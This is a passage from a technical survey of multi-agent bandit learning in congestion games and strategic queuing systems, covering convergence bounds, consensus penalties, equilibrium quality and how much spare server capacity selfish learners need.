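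In another example, link B costs 1.4 times as much as link A at every load, and the step is even larger. Palaiopanos and colleagues found a starting point from which the probabilities repeat every three rounds. A theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that cycles of every length exist, and that play never settles into a cycle from uncountably many starting points. This is chaos in the mathematical sense, but the theorem does not establish how common such starting points are.

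The evidence for cycles and chaos is limited because both examples assume that the agents start with exactly the same probabilities. The update formulas widen any difference between the agents in every round. If one agent starts at 60% and the other at 50%, the exponential version puts them on separate links with over 99% probability after three updates, even with the huge step. The cycle, like the UCB trap, requires two identical agents.

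The linear version converges in every congestion game. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the expected value of Rosenthal's potential falls with every update until the probabilities stop changing. The agents can have different step sizes, as long as all factors stay positive. If every resource starts with a positive probability and the resting points are isolated, the limit is a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. In the table, the agents stop at 50%, where each has a cost of 1.5.

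These updates use the expected cost of every resource, which a bandit learner does not observe. It can estimate these costs by dividing each cost it observes by the probability with which it chose that resource. For example, if an agent uses a resource in 10% of rounds and incurs a cost of 2 each time, it records 20 in those rounds and 0 in the others, which averages 2. The estimate becomes more erratic as the probability shrinks, so the agent must keep trying every resource occasionally.

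Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos showed in 2017 that exponential weights can still converge with this kind of feedback. According to Michou and colleagues, their proof covers generic potential games, meaning those without coincidences such as certain ties. Play reaches a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if exploration declines at a suitable rate. In 2021, Giannou and others found that a broad family of such rules is stable near strict equilibria, where any agent would lose by moving, but not near mixed ones. Neither result establishes how long convergence takes.

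### How many rounds it takes

Researchers measure progress toward equilibrium by exploitability, the most that any agent could save by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

Cui and colleagues gave the first bound for independent agents that does not depend on the number of possible routes. With 19 pairs of parallel roads in a row, for example, there are 524,288 routes but only 38 roads. An agent that treated every route as a separate option could never try them all often enough. Cui and colleagues' agents instead share what they learn about a road across all routes that use it. They get within ε of equilibrium after a number of rounds of order

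N¹²K⁹ / ε⁶

If a central authority sees all agents' rewards and assigns their routes, it can use a version of UCB that needs about NK²/ε² rounds. For two agents, two resources and an ε of 0.1, the formulas give 800 rounds with the authority and two trillion without it, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. These are proven upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller. The authority also aims for an equilibrium, which may be worse than the best allocation. Cui and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that recommends equilibrium routes so that no driver gains by ignoring the recommendation.

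Their independent agents have no guarantee of low regret if the others follow a different rule. Cui and colleagues left open whether one rule could provide both low regret and convergence, and Panageas and colleagues found one. Each agent keeps a probability for every road and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a route at random so that it uses each road with the intended probability. A mix of at most K + 1 routes is always enough.
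2. It observes the delay on each road it used and divides it by that road's probability, which gives a correct estimate on average.
3. It lowers the probabilities of costly roads, with steps that shrink like t^(−3/5).
4. It adjusts the probabilities so that they still describe a mix of complete routes and none falls below a minimum, which shrinks like t^(−1/5).

The method works because agents that each reduce their own expected cost are all taking noisy downhill steps on the same function, Rosenthal's potential, which none of them computes.

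If all agents follow the rule, their average exploitability over T rounds falls like T^(−1/5), so halving it can take 32 times as many rounds. An agent's regret is at most of order T^(4/5) whatever the others do, so the limit on total cost also applies. In simulations with two agents on the network with 524,288 routes, exploitability fell roughly like T^(−1/2), much faster than the proof guarantees.

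If average exploitability is 0.01, exploitability can still exceed 0.1 in up to a tenth of the rounds, and the agents cannot tell which ones. Panageas and colleagues can therefore guarantee an approximate equilibrium only for a round picked at random from the whole run, not for the latest round.

Drivers who know only their total travel time have even less information, but *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi and others, 2024) shows that they can also reach low average exploitability.

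### Pulling agents together with a penalty

In November 2026, Michou and colleagues published a learning rule with a guarantee that holds in every round. The rule requires all agents to have the same options and every resource to get strictly worse for its users with each additional user. Equal sharing meets the second condition, but the collision model with more than two agents does not, because colliding with two others is no worse for an agent than colliding with one.

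The target is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all agents use the same probabilities. Every game of this kind has exactly one, so the agents don't have to agree on which equilibrium to choose. On the two identical links, however, this is the fifty-fifty equilibrium that multiplicative updates move away from. Michou and colleagues therefore add a consensus penalty, which makes each agent act as if a resource cost

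expected cost + ρ × (own probability − average probability of all agents)

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two agents use link A with probabilities of 60% and 40%. For the first agent, A has an expected cost of 1.4 and B of 1.6, so it would normally use A even more. With ρ = 2, the penalty adds 0.2 to A and takes 0.2 off B. Now A appears to cost 1.6 and B 1.4, and the agent moves back towards the other.

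If ρ is large enough, the potential plus the penalty has a single lowest point, and there is no other point where downhill steps could stop. For linear costs, ρ must exceed the largest cost increase that one more user causes, which is 1 on the two links. The penalty is zero when all agents use the same probabilities, so it does not move the equilibrium.

An agent can't see the others' probabilities, but it can estimate them from the load. When it uses a resource, it counts the other agents there, divides this number by its own probability of choosing the resource, and records the result. In the other rounds it records zero. If it uses link A half the time and the other agent uses A 80% of the time, the two meet there in 40% of rounds, and the agent records 2 each time. The average over all rounds is 0.8, the other agent's true probability.

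Each agent must therefore observe the cost and the load of every resource it uses. If it knows exactly how cost depends on load, it can work out the load from the cost. It must also know N and enough about the cost functions to set ρ and the step sizes. A server could report how many jobs it is running, but the radio device in Rennes could not use this rule because it learned only whether an acknowledgement came back.

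If all agents follow the rule, the expected largest gain from deviating is at most of order t^(−1/3) in every round t, from any starting point. The agents' action probabilities also converge to the equilibrium with probability 1. Halving this bound takes eight times as many rounds, compared with 32 times as many for Panageas and colleagues' bound on the average gain.

Exploration prevents faster convergence with these settings. In round t, agents choose an exploratory mix of resources with a probability proportional to t^(−1/3), for example 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round one million. Less exploration would keep play closer to equilibrium but make the estimates more erratic. Michou and colleagues confirm that the rate is exact for this schedule, using an example with two agents and two links whose costs are the load and the load plus 3. Both agents should always use the lower-cost link,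 but they keep trying the other one when they explore.

The penalty hurts the learner if the other agent does not cooperate. Suppose the opponent always uses link A. The best response is to use B, for a loss of 1, but the penalty leads the learner to imitate the opponent. It ends up choosing A with probability 1 − 1/ρ, so its regret grows linearly. With ρ = 2, it joins the opponent half the time and its average loss is 1.5.

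With ρ = 1.1, the learner joins a stubborn opponent only 9% of the time. Each then has a cost of about 1.09, much less than the 1.5 each would have if both followed the rule. Michou and colleagues suggest that an agent should monitor its regret and permanently drop the penalty if it gets too high, but they do not prove a guarantee for the combined rule.

### Resources whose condition changes

In the games discussed so far, a resource's cost depends only on its current load. On a road, heavy traffic also makes accidents more likely, and an accident slows later drivers. Cui and colleagues modelled this by giving each resource a state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend on its load. Their learning algorithm for these games requires a central authority.

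*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, September 2026) gave the first bounds for independent agents in such games. Each agent observes the state and its own costs. Average exploitability falls as T^(−1/4) if the agents hold their strategies fixed while they collect data, and as T^(−2/15) if they update after every observation.

Both bounds also contain error terms that do not shrink with time. One arises because these games have only an approximate potential, so an agent's saving can differ from the change in the potential. Another depends on how strongly a single agent's choice affects the next state. The bounds are therefore most useful when each agent has little effect on the state, as with one driver among thousands.

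The table compares the bounds for independent agents. Its last column shows the factor by which the number of rounds must grow to halve each bound, excluding Etesami's fixed error terms.

| Rule | What an agent sees | Exploitability | Rounds to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Costs of its resources | T^(−1/6) on average | 64 times |
| Panageas and colleagues | Costs of its resources | T^(−1/5) on average | 32 times |
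| Michou and colleagues | Costs and loads of its resources | t^(−1/3) in every round | 8 times |
| Etesami, updating constantly | State and its own cost | T^(−2/15) on average | 181 times |

### An equilibrium no better than random choice

Exploitability measures how close agents are to an equilibrium, not how good that equilibrium is. With the two identical links, exploitability is zero both when each agent has its own link and at the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Each agent's loss is 1 in the first case but averages 1.5 in the second, because the agents share a link half the time.

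| Two agents on two identical links | Average cost per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent on each link | 1 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 1.5 |
| Cycle under the exponential update | 1.75 |
| Both always on the same link | 2 |

Low regret alone guarantees very little here, because the general bound of 5/2 only limits the average cost to 2.5, and even the worst possible allocation has a cost of 2.

Michou and colleagues' rule converges to the mixed equilibrium, which on identical links means choosing uniformly at random. Agents that flipped a coin from the start, without learning, would do equally well. Because the rule converges from any starting point, even agents that begin on separate links move away from that better equilibrium, and each agent's cost rises from 1 to 1.5. Of the two sources of loss, only convergence to a worse equilibrium contributes here, since the best pure equilibrium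 wastes nothing.

The relative loss from reaching the symmetric mixed equilibrium instead of a pure one depends on crowding. If N agents share K identical links and N is a multiple of K, each agent faces a load of N/K at a pure equilibrium and an expected load of 1 + (N − 1)/K at the symmetric one.

| Agents | Links | Pure equilibrium | Symmetric equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
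| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 50.5 | 1.01 |

With many agents per link, random fluctuations in load hardly matter, so the symmetric equilibrium is nearly as good as the pure one. With about as many links as agents, the symmetric equilibrium causes almost twice as much congestion for agents as the pure one.

One argument for the symmetric equilibrium is fairness, since all agents have the same expected cost, but that cost may be higher than any agent's cost at a pure equilibrium. In Palaiopanos and colleagues' example with unequal links, one agent has a cost of 1 and the other 1.4 at a pure equilibrium, in units where the better link's cost equals its load. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent uses the better link 75% of the time and has an expected cost of 1.75. If the agents took turns on the two links, each would have an average cost of 1.2,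 but this requires coordination.

Rules that lead to pure equilibria avoid the loss from randomising. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) gives this as a reason to study specific rules, because pure equilibria can be much better than the worst low-regret play. When each agent uses one link and costs are linear or constant, the price of anarchy is 4/3 for pure equilibria, according to Roughgarden, and higher for mixed ones.

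Two agents nearly reach the limit of 4/3 if one link's cost equals its load and the other link's cost is always 2.01. At the only equilibrium, both agents use the first link at a cost of 2 each, for a total of 4. If one of them switched to the other link, the total would fall to 3.01.

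## Queues of work: how much spare capacity selfish learning needs

In the games so far, a loss in one round does not affect later rounds. In a computer network, the sender has to resend any packet that a server fails to process, so a loss now means more traffic later. If losses keep accumulating, the backlog grows without limit. We therefore measure the harm from selfish learning by how much spare capacity the servers need to prevent this.

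### A game in which losses carry over

Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, modelled N queues that share K servers. Each queue is an agent and each server a resource. A round has four steps:

1. Each queue receives a new packet with a fixed probability, its arrival rate.
2. Each queue that has packets sends its oldest one to a server of its choice.
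3. Each server picks the oldest packet it receives and processes it with a fixed probability, its service rate.
4. All unprocessed packets return to their queues. A queue learns only whether its own packet got through.

The bounds on total cost in the previous section assume that every round is a fresh copy of the same game. This suits commuting, because Monday's traffic jam clears by Tuesday morning. In a queue, however, the backlog carries over from round to round, and because older packets go first, a queue's choices now affect how often it succeeds later.

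Individual regret does not measure this effect, because it holds the actual history fixed. If a queue had used a different server all along, its backlog and priority would have been different, and so would its rivals'.

Gaitonde and Tardos therefore ask whether the system is stable, meaning that the expected number of waiting packets stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. A single queue with one server is stable only if the service rate exceeds the arrival rate. If both rates are 0.5, the expected backlog grows like the square root of time, because a backlog built up by a run of bad luck has no tendency to shrink.

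With several queues, a controller can keep the system stable if and only if, for every k up to N, the k fastest servers have a higher total rate than the k busiest queues. A queue can use only one server per round, so even a hundred slow servers can't keep one very busy queue stable. The capacity ratio is the factor by which all arrival rates could rise before this condition fails, so central control needs a ratio only just above 1.

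### Why low regret needs twice the capacity

Gaitonde and Tardos proved that the system is stable if the ratio is above 2 and every queue has low regret with high probability over long stretches of time. EXP3.P.1, a variant of EXP3, meets this regret requirement, but selfish UCB is not guaranteed to.

To see where the 2 comes from, we take a long stretch of rounds and call a packet old if its age exceeds some threshold. If J ≤ K queues still have old packets at the end, we pair each with one of the J fastest servers and count only the rounds in which a server can process a packet.

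If a server receives an old packet in such a round, it clears one. If it doesn't, the queue paired with it could have sent an old packet there, which would have had priority over any younger one. Low regret means that the queue cleared about as many packets as it would have cleared by always using that server. Therefore, apart from a small error,

old packets cleared ≥ the J servers' able rounds with an old packet

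old packets cleared ≥ the J servers' able rounds without one

Adding the two lines shows that the system clears old packets at a rate of at least half the combined rate of the J fastest servers. If half that combined rate exceeds the total arrival rate at the J busiest queues, the old backlog shrinks.

Gaitonde and Tardos also show that no smaller factor is enough. In their example, each of N queues has an arrival rate of (N + 1)/N². One server has rate 1, and the other N − 1 each have rate (N − 1)/N². Every queue always uses the fast server and gets an equal share of it.

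| Queues | Arrival rate per queue | Share of the fast server | Rate of a slow server | Capacity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.96 |

A share of the fast server is always slightly better than a slow server, so no queue has regret. But each queue receives more packets than it clears. With ten queues, the total backlog grows by 0.1 packets per round while nine servers stand idle. As the number of queues rises, the ratio approaches 2 and the system remains unstable.

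The guarantee also depends on servers picking the oldest packet. If they pick at random, some systems are unstable at equilibrium even with a capacity ratio of order N^(1/3), because many queues with little traffic can crowd the best servers and leave too little capacity for a busy queue. If servers pick the oldest packet, the busy queue's packets gain priority as they age, which pushes the other queues towards slower servers.

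### What patient queues can achieve

In *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), Gaitonde and Tardos show that minimising regret can be short-sighted. Two queues each have an arrival rate of 0.51, and two servers have rates of 1 and 0.49. If both queues always use the fast server, each clears 0.5 packets per round, slightly more than it would at the slow one. But 1.02 packets arrive per round and only one leaves, so the backlog grows.

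Suppose one queue now sends a small share of its packets to the slow server. By their formula for long-run growth, a share just above 4% stops both backlogs from growing, since 4.1% of 0.49 covers the missing 0.02. That queue has regret, because each try at the slow server looks like a mistake in that round. It still gains in the long run, partly because its packets age in the meantime and so have priority more often when it returns to the fast server.

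Gaitonde and Tardos then define a patient game in which each queue chooses fixed probabilities for the servers. Its cost is the long-run rate at which the age of its oldest packet grows. They proved that every Nash equilibrium of this game is stable if the capacity ratio is above

e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.58

In the worst case, N identical queues each choose uniformly at random among N identical servers. When all queues have packets, a given server receives none with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ. This is 25% for two queues and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. With many queues, the servers therefore work only about 63% of the time, so the system needs about 1.6 times the capacity it would need under coordinated allocation.

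This threshold applies to equilibria rather than to learning, because it assumes that queues have already found their best long-run probabilities. It left open whether any learning rule without a controller could be stable below 2.

### A patient kind of regret

Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet (2021), in *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems*, first considered whether queues could learn patience by minimising policy regret. Policy regret compares the number of packets a queue cleared with the number it would have cleared had it used the same fixed probabilities from the start, accounting for how they would have changed later backlogs and priorities.

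They found that low policy regret does not guarantee stability when the capacity ratio is below 2 either. Their example has N queues and N servers, where N is even. Each queue has an arrival rate of 1/N and each server has a rate of 2/N − 1/N², so the capacity ratio is 2 − 1/N. The queues follow a two-stage timetable that repeats over longer and longer periods. In the first stage, queues move from server to server in pairs, so half the servers are idle. In the second, the queues still rotate among the servers, but each has a server to itself.

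With ten queues, each queue's backlog grows by 0.005 packets per round in the first stage and shrinks by 0.09 per round in the second. The backlog therefore grows overall if the first stage takes up more than about 95% of each period. A queue that switches from the timetable to fixed probabilities clears slightly more packets in the first stage, but in the second it keeps colliding with queues that are still rotating. With a suitable split between the stages, switching leaves the queue worse off overall, so the queues have low policy regret even though their backlogs grow.

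Real learners are unlikely to reach this timetable by themselves. The example rules out a general guarantee based on policy regret alone, but it doesn't show that patient learners usually fail. Sentenac and colleagues took the example as a reason to let the queues cooperate.

### A shared plan without messages

The algorithm ADEQUA (A Decentralized Queuing Algorithm) is stable at any capacity ratio above 1. The queues send no messages, but each must know the number of queues, N, and have its own number. All queues must also use the same sequence of random numbers, so that in each round they either all explore or all follow their current plan.

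When they explore the servers, every queue goes to a different one, so a failure reflects the server's rate and not a rival. When they explore arrival rates, the queues form pairs, and each pair gets its own randomly chosen server. A queue sends a packet there only if one has just arrived. If both do, their packets are equally old and the server picks one at random. A queue that sends a packet therefore succeeds with probability

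average service rate × (1 − partner's arrival rate / 2)

If the average service rate is 0.5 and the queue succeeds 40% of the time, it infers that its partner's arrival rate is 0.4.

In all other rounds, each queue uses its estimates to make a plan for the whole system:

1. It calculates what share of rounds each queue should spend at each server, so that every queue clears more packets than it receives.
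2. It breaks these shares down into complete assignments that never send two queues to the same server.
3. It uses the next shared random number to select one of the assignments, and goes to its own server in that assignment.

A suitable plan for the two queues with arrival rates of 0.51 is to swap servers at random, so that each queue uses the fast server half the time. Each queue can then clear 0.745 packets per round.

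The queues' estimates differ slightly. Standard methods for the first step sort the rates, so a tiny difference can change the order and produce a completely different plan. Two queues with different plans may collide often. Sentenac and colleagues designed versions of both calculations in which similar estimates give similar plans, so collisions become rare as the estimates improve.

In the long run, the expected backlog approaches that of a central schedule. The plan also gives patient queues little reason to defect, because they try to minimize the growth rate of their backlog, and that rate is already zero. But the proven upper bound on the backlog contains the factor 2^(5(K² − K + 1)), which is about 4 × 10¹⁹ for four servers.

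In simulations, backlogs were much smaller. Sentenac and colleagues compared ADEQUA with EXP3.P.1 on two systems, each with four queues and four servers. In the four-queue example from the table above, which has a capacity ratio of 1.25, the backlog kept growing under EXP3.P.1. Under ADEQUA, it rose during the learning phase and then fell to a steady level.

In the other system, each server's service rate was 2.1 times the corresponding queue's arrival rate. Both algorithms were stable, but ADEQUA took longer to learn. In these tests, it explored with probability (N + K)/t^(1/4) in round t. With four queues and four servers, that means exploring in each of the first 4,096 rounds and still in about a quarter of rounds after a million. Selfish learning can therefore be the better choice when capacity is ample.

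### Bids in place of shared random numbers

In *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems*, Freund, Lykouris and Weng (2022) remove the need for queue numbers and shared random numbers. They also allow a server's rate to depend on which queue it serves. In their system, each queue attaches a bid to its request, and the server picks the request with the highest bid instead of the one with the oldest packet.

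At the start of each epoch, a queue values every server at its service rate multiplied by the queue's own backlog. It keeps a private price for each server, starting at zero, and bids where value minus price is highest. If it goes unserved for long enough, it concludes that another queue has outbid it, raises the price of the server where value minus price is now highest, and bids there. Longer queues can bid more, so the servers tend to go where they reduce the backlog most. The queues then keep their servers until the epoch ends.

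To learn the service rates, a queue occasionally explores for a whole epoch with a random bid above all ordinary ones. Ordinary bidders then can't outbid it and cause failures that would distort its estimates.

The limit on the backlog now grows only polynomially with the number of queues and servers, and in simulations the method settled faster than ADEQUA. With the settings used in the proof, the method is still very slow. In the four-queue example, each epoch lasts more than 150 million rounds even if the service rates are known. The queues also need a common clock and a lower bound on the spare capacity. Bidding carries no penalty, so a selfish queue could outbid the others, and Freund and colleagues assume that no queue does.

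### Servers that can hold one packet

Selfish learners can also manage with less capacity if the servers can hold packets. In *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025) gave each server a buffer that holds one packet until the server succeeds in processing it. A server with a full buffer rejects new packets, and a queue learns only whether the server accepted its packet.

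Buffers let a queue use several servers at once. Suppose a queue has an arrival rate of 0.5 and every server has a rate of 1/3. No number of these servers is enough without buffers, but two are enough with them if the queue alternates between the servers, because each server then has two rounds to finish a packet and succeeds 56% of the time.

Abel and colleagues dropped the earlier requirement that servers favour old packets. They proved that low-regret queues are stable if no arrival rate exceeds 0.5 and total capacity is more than three times total arrivals, and that a factor below 2 is not always enough. In simulations of three queues using EXP3, the backlog grew steadily only when arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity. They also cite a different remedy from *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (Baudin, Scarsini and Venel, 2023). In that model, queues may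 hold jobs back but incur a penalty for any left unfinished at the end of an episode, and large enough penalties keep the system stable.

In *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (October 2026), Palma Foster and Tardos found the exact capacity requirement for servers with one-packet buffers. If a is the highest arrival rate of any queue, total capacity must exceed total arrivals by a factor of 1/(1 − a).

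| Highest arrival rate of any queue | Capacity needed, relative to arrivals |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 |

Many queues with little traffic each therefore need almost no spare capacity, even though they learn selfishly. The proof follows the total backlog and the longest queue together. Let A be the total arrival rate, S the total service rate, and b the share of rounds in which the least busy server holds a packet. All servers are busy at least that often, so they clear at least bS packets per round. In the remaining rounds, the longest queue could have placed a packet with the least busy server, so low regret means that it clears at least 1 − b per round. Hence, per round and apart from small errors,

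growth of the total backlog ≤ A − bS

growth of the longest queue ≤ a − (1 − b)

We can cancel b by multiplying the second line by S and adding it to the first, which leaves A − (1 − a)S. If this is negative, the weighted sum of the two backlogs shrinks whenever it gets large.

The example that shows the factor is tight has only one queue, so it involves no competition. The queue has an arrival rate of 0.5 and chooses uniformly at random among 100 servers with a rate of 1/101 each. Total capacity is 0.99, almost twice the arrival rate, but the servers accept only half of the packets the queue sends, so the backlog is not bounded. The queue has no regret, because at any moment each server is equally likely to be free. If it cycled through the servers instead, they would have longer to finish each packet and would accept 63%.

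Palma Foster and Tardos proved that a single low-regret queue with a constant backlog gets at least 77% of the best possible acceptance rate. In a simulation with servers of rates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, EXP3's acceptance rate settled at 60.6% after 100 million rounds, almost exactly the minimum that low regret guarantees for those rates. Their upper bound for any policy with the same feedback was 68.5%. They leave open how much spare capacity selfish learners need when servers have larger buffers.
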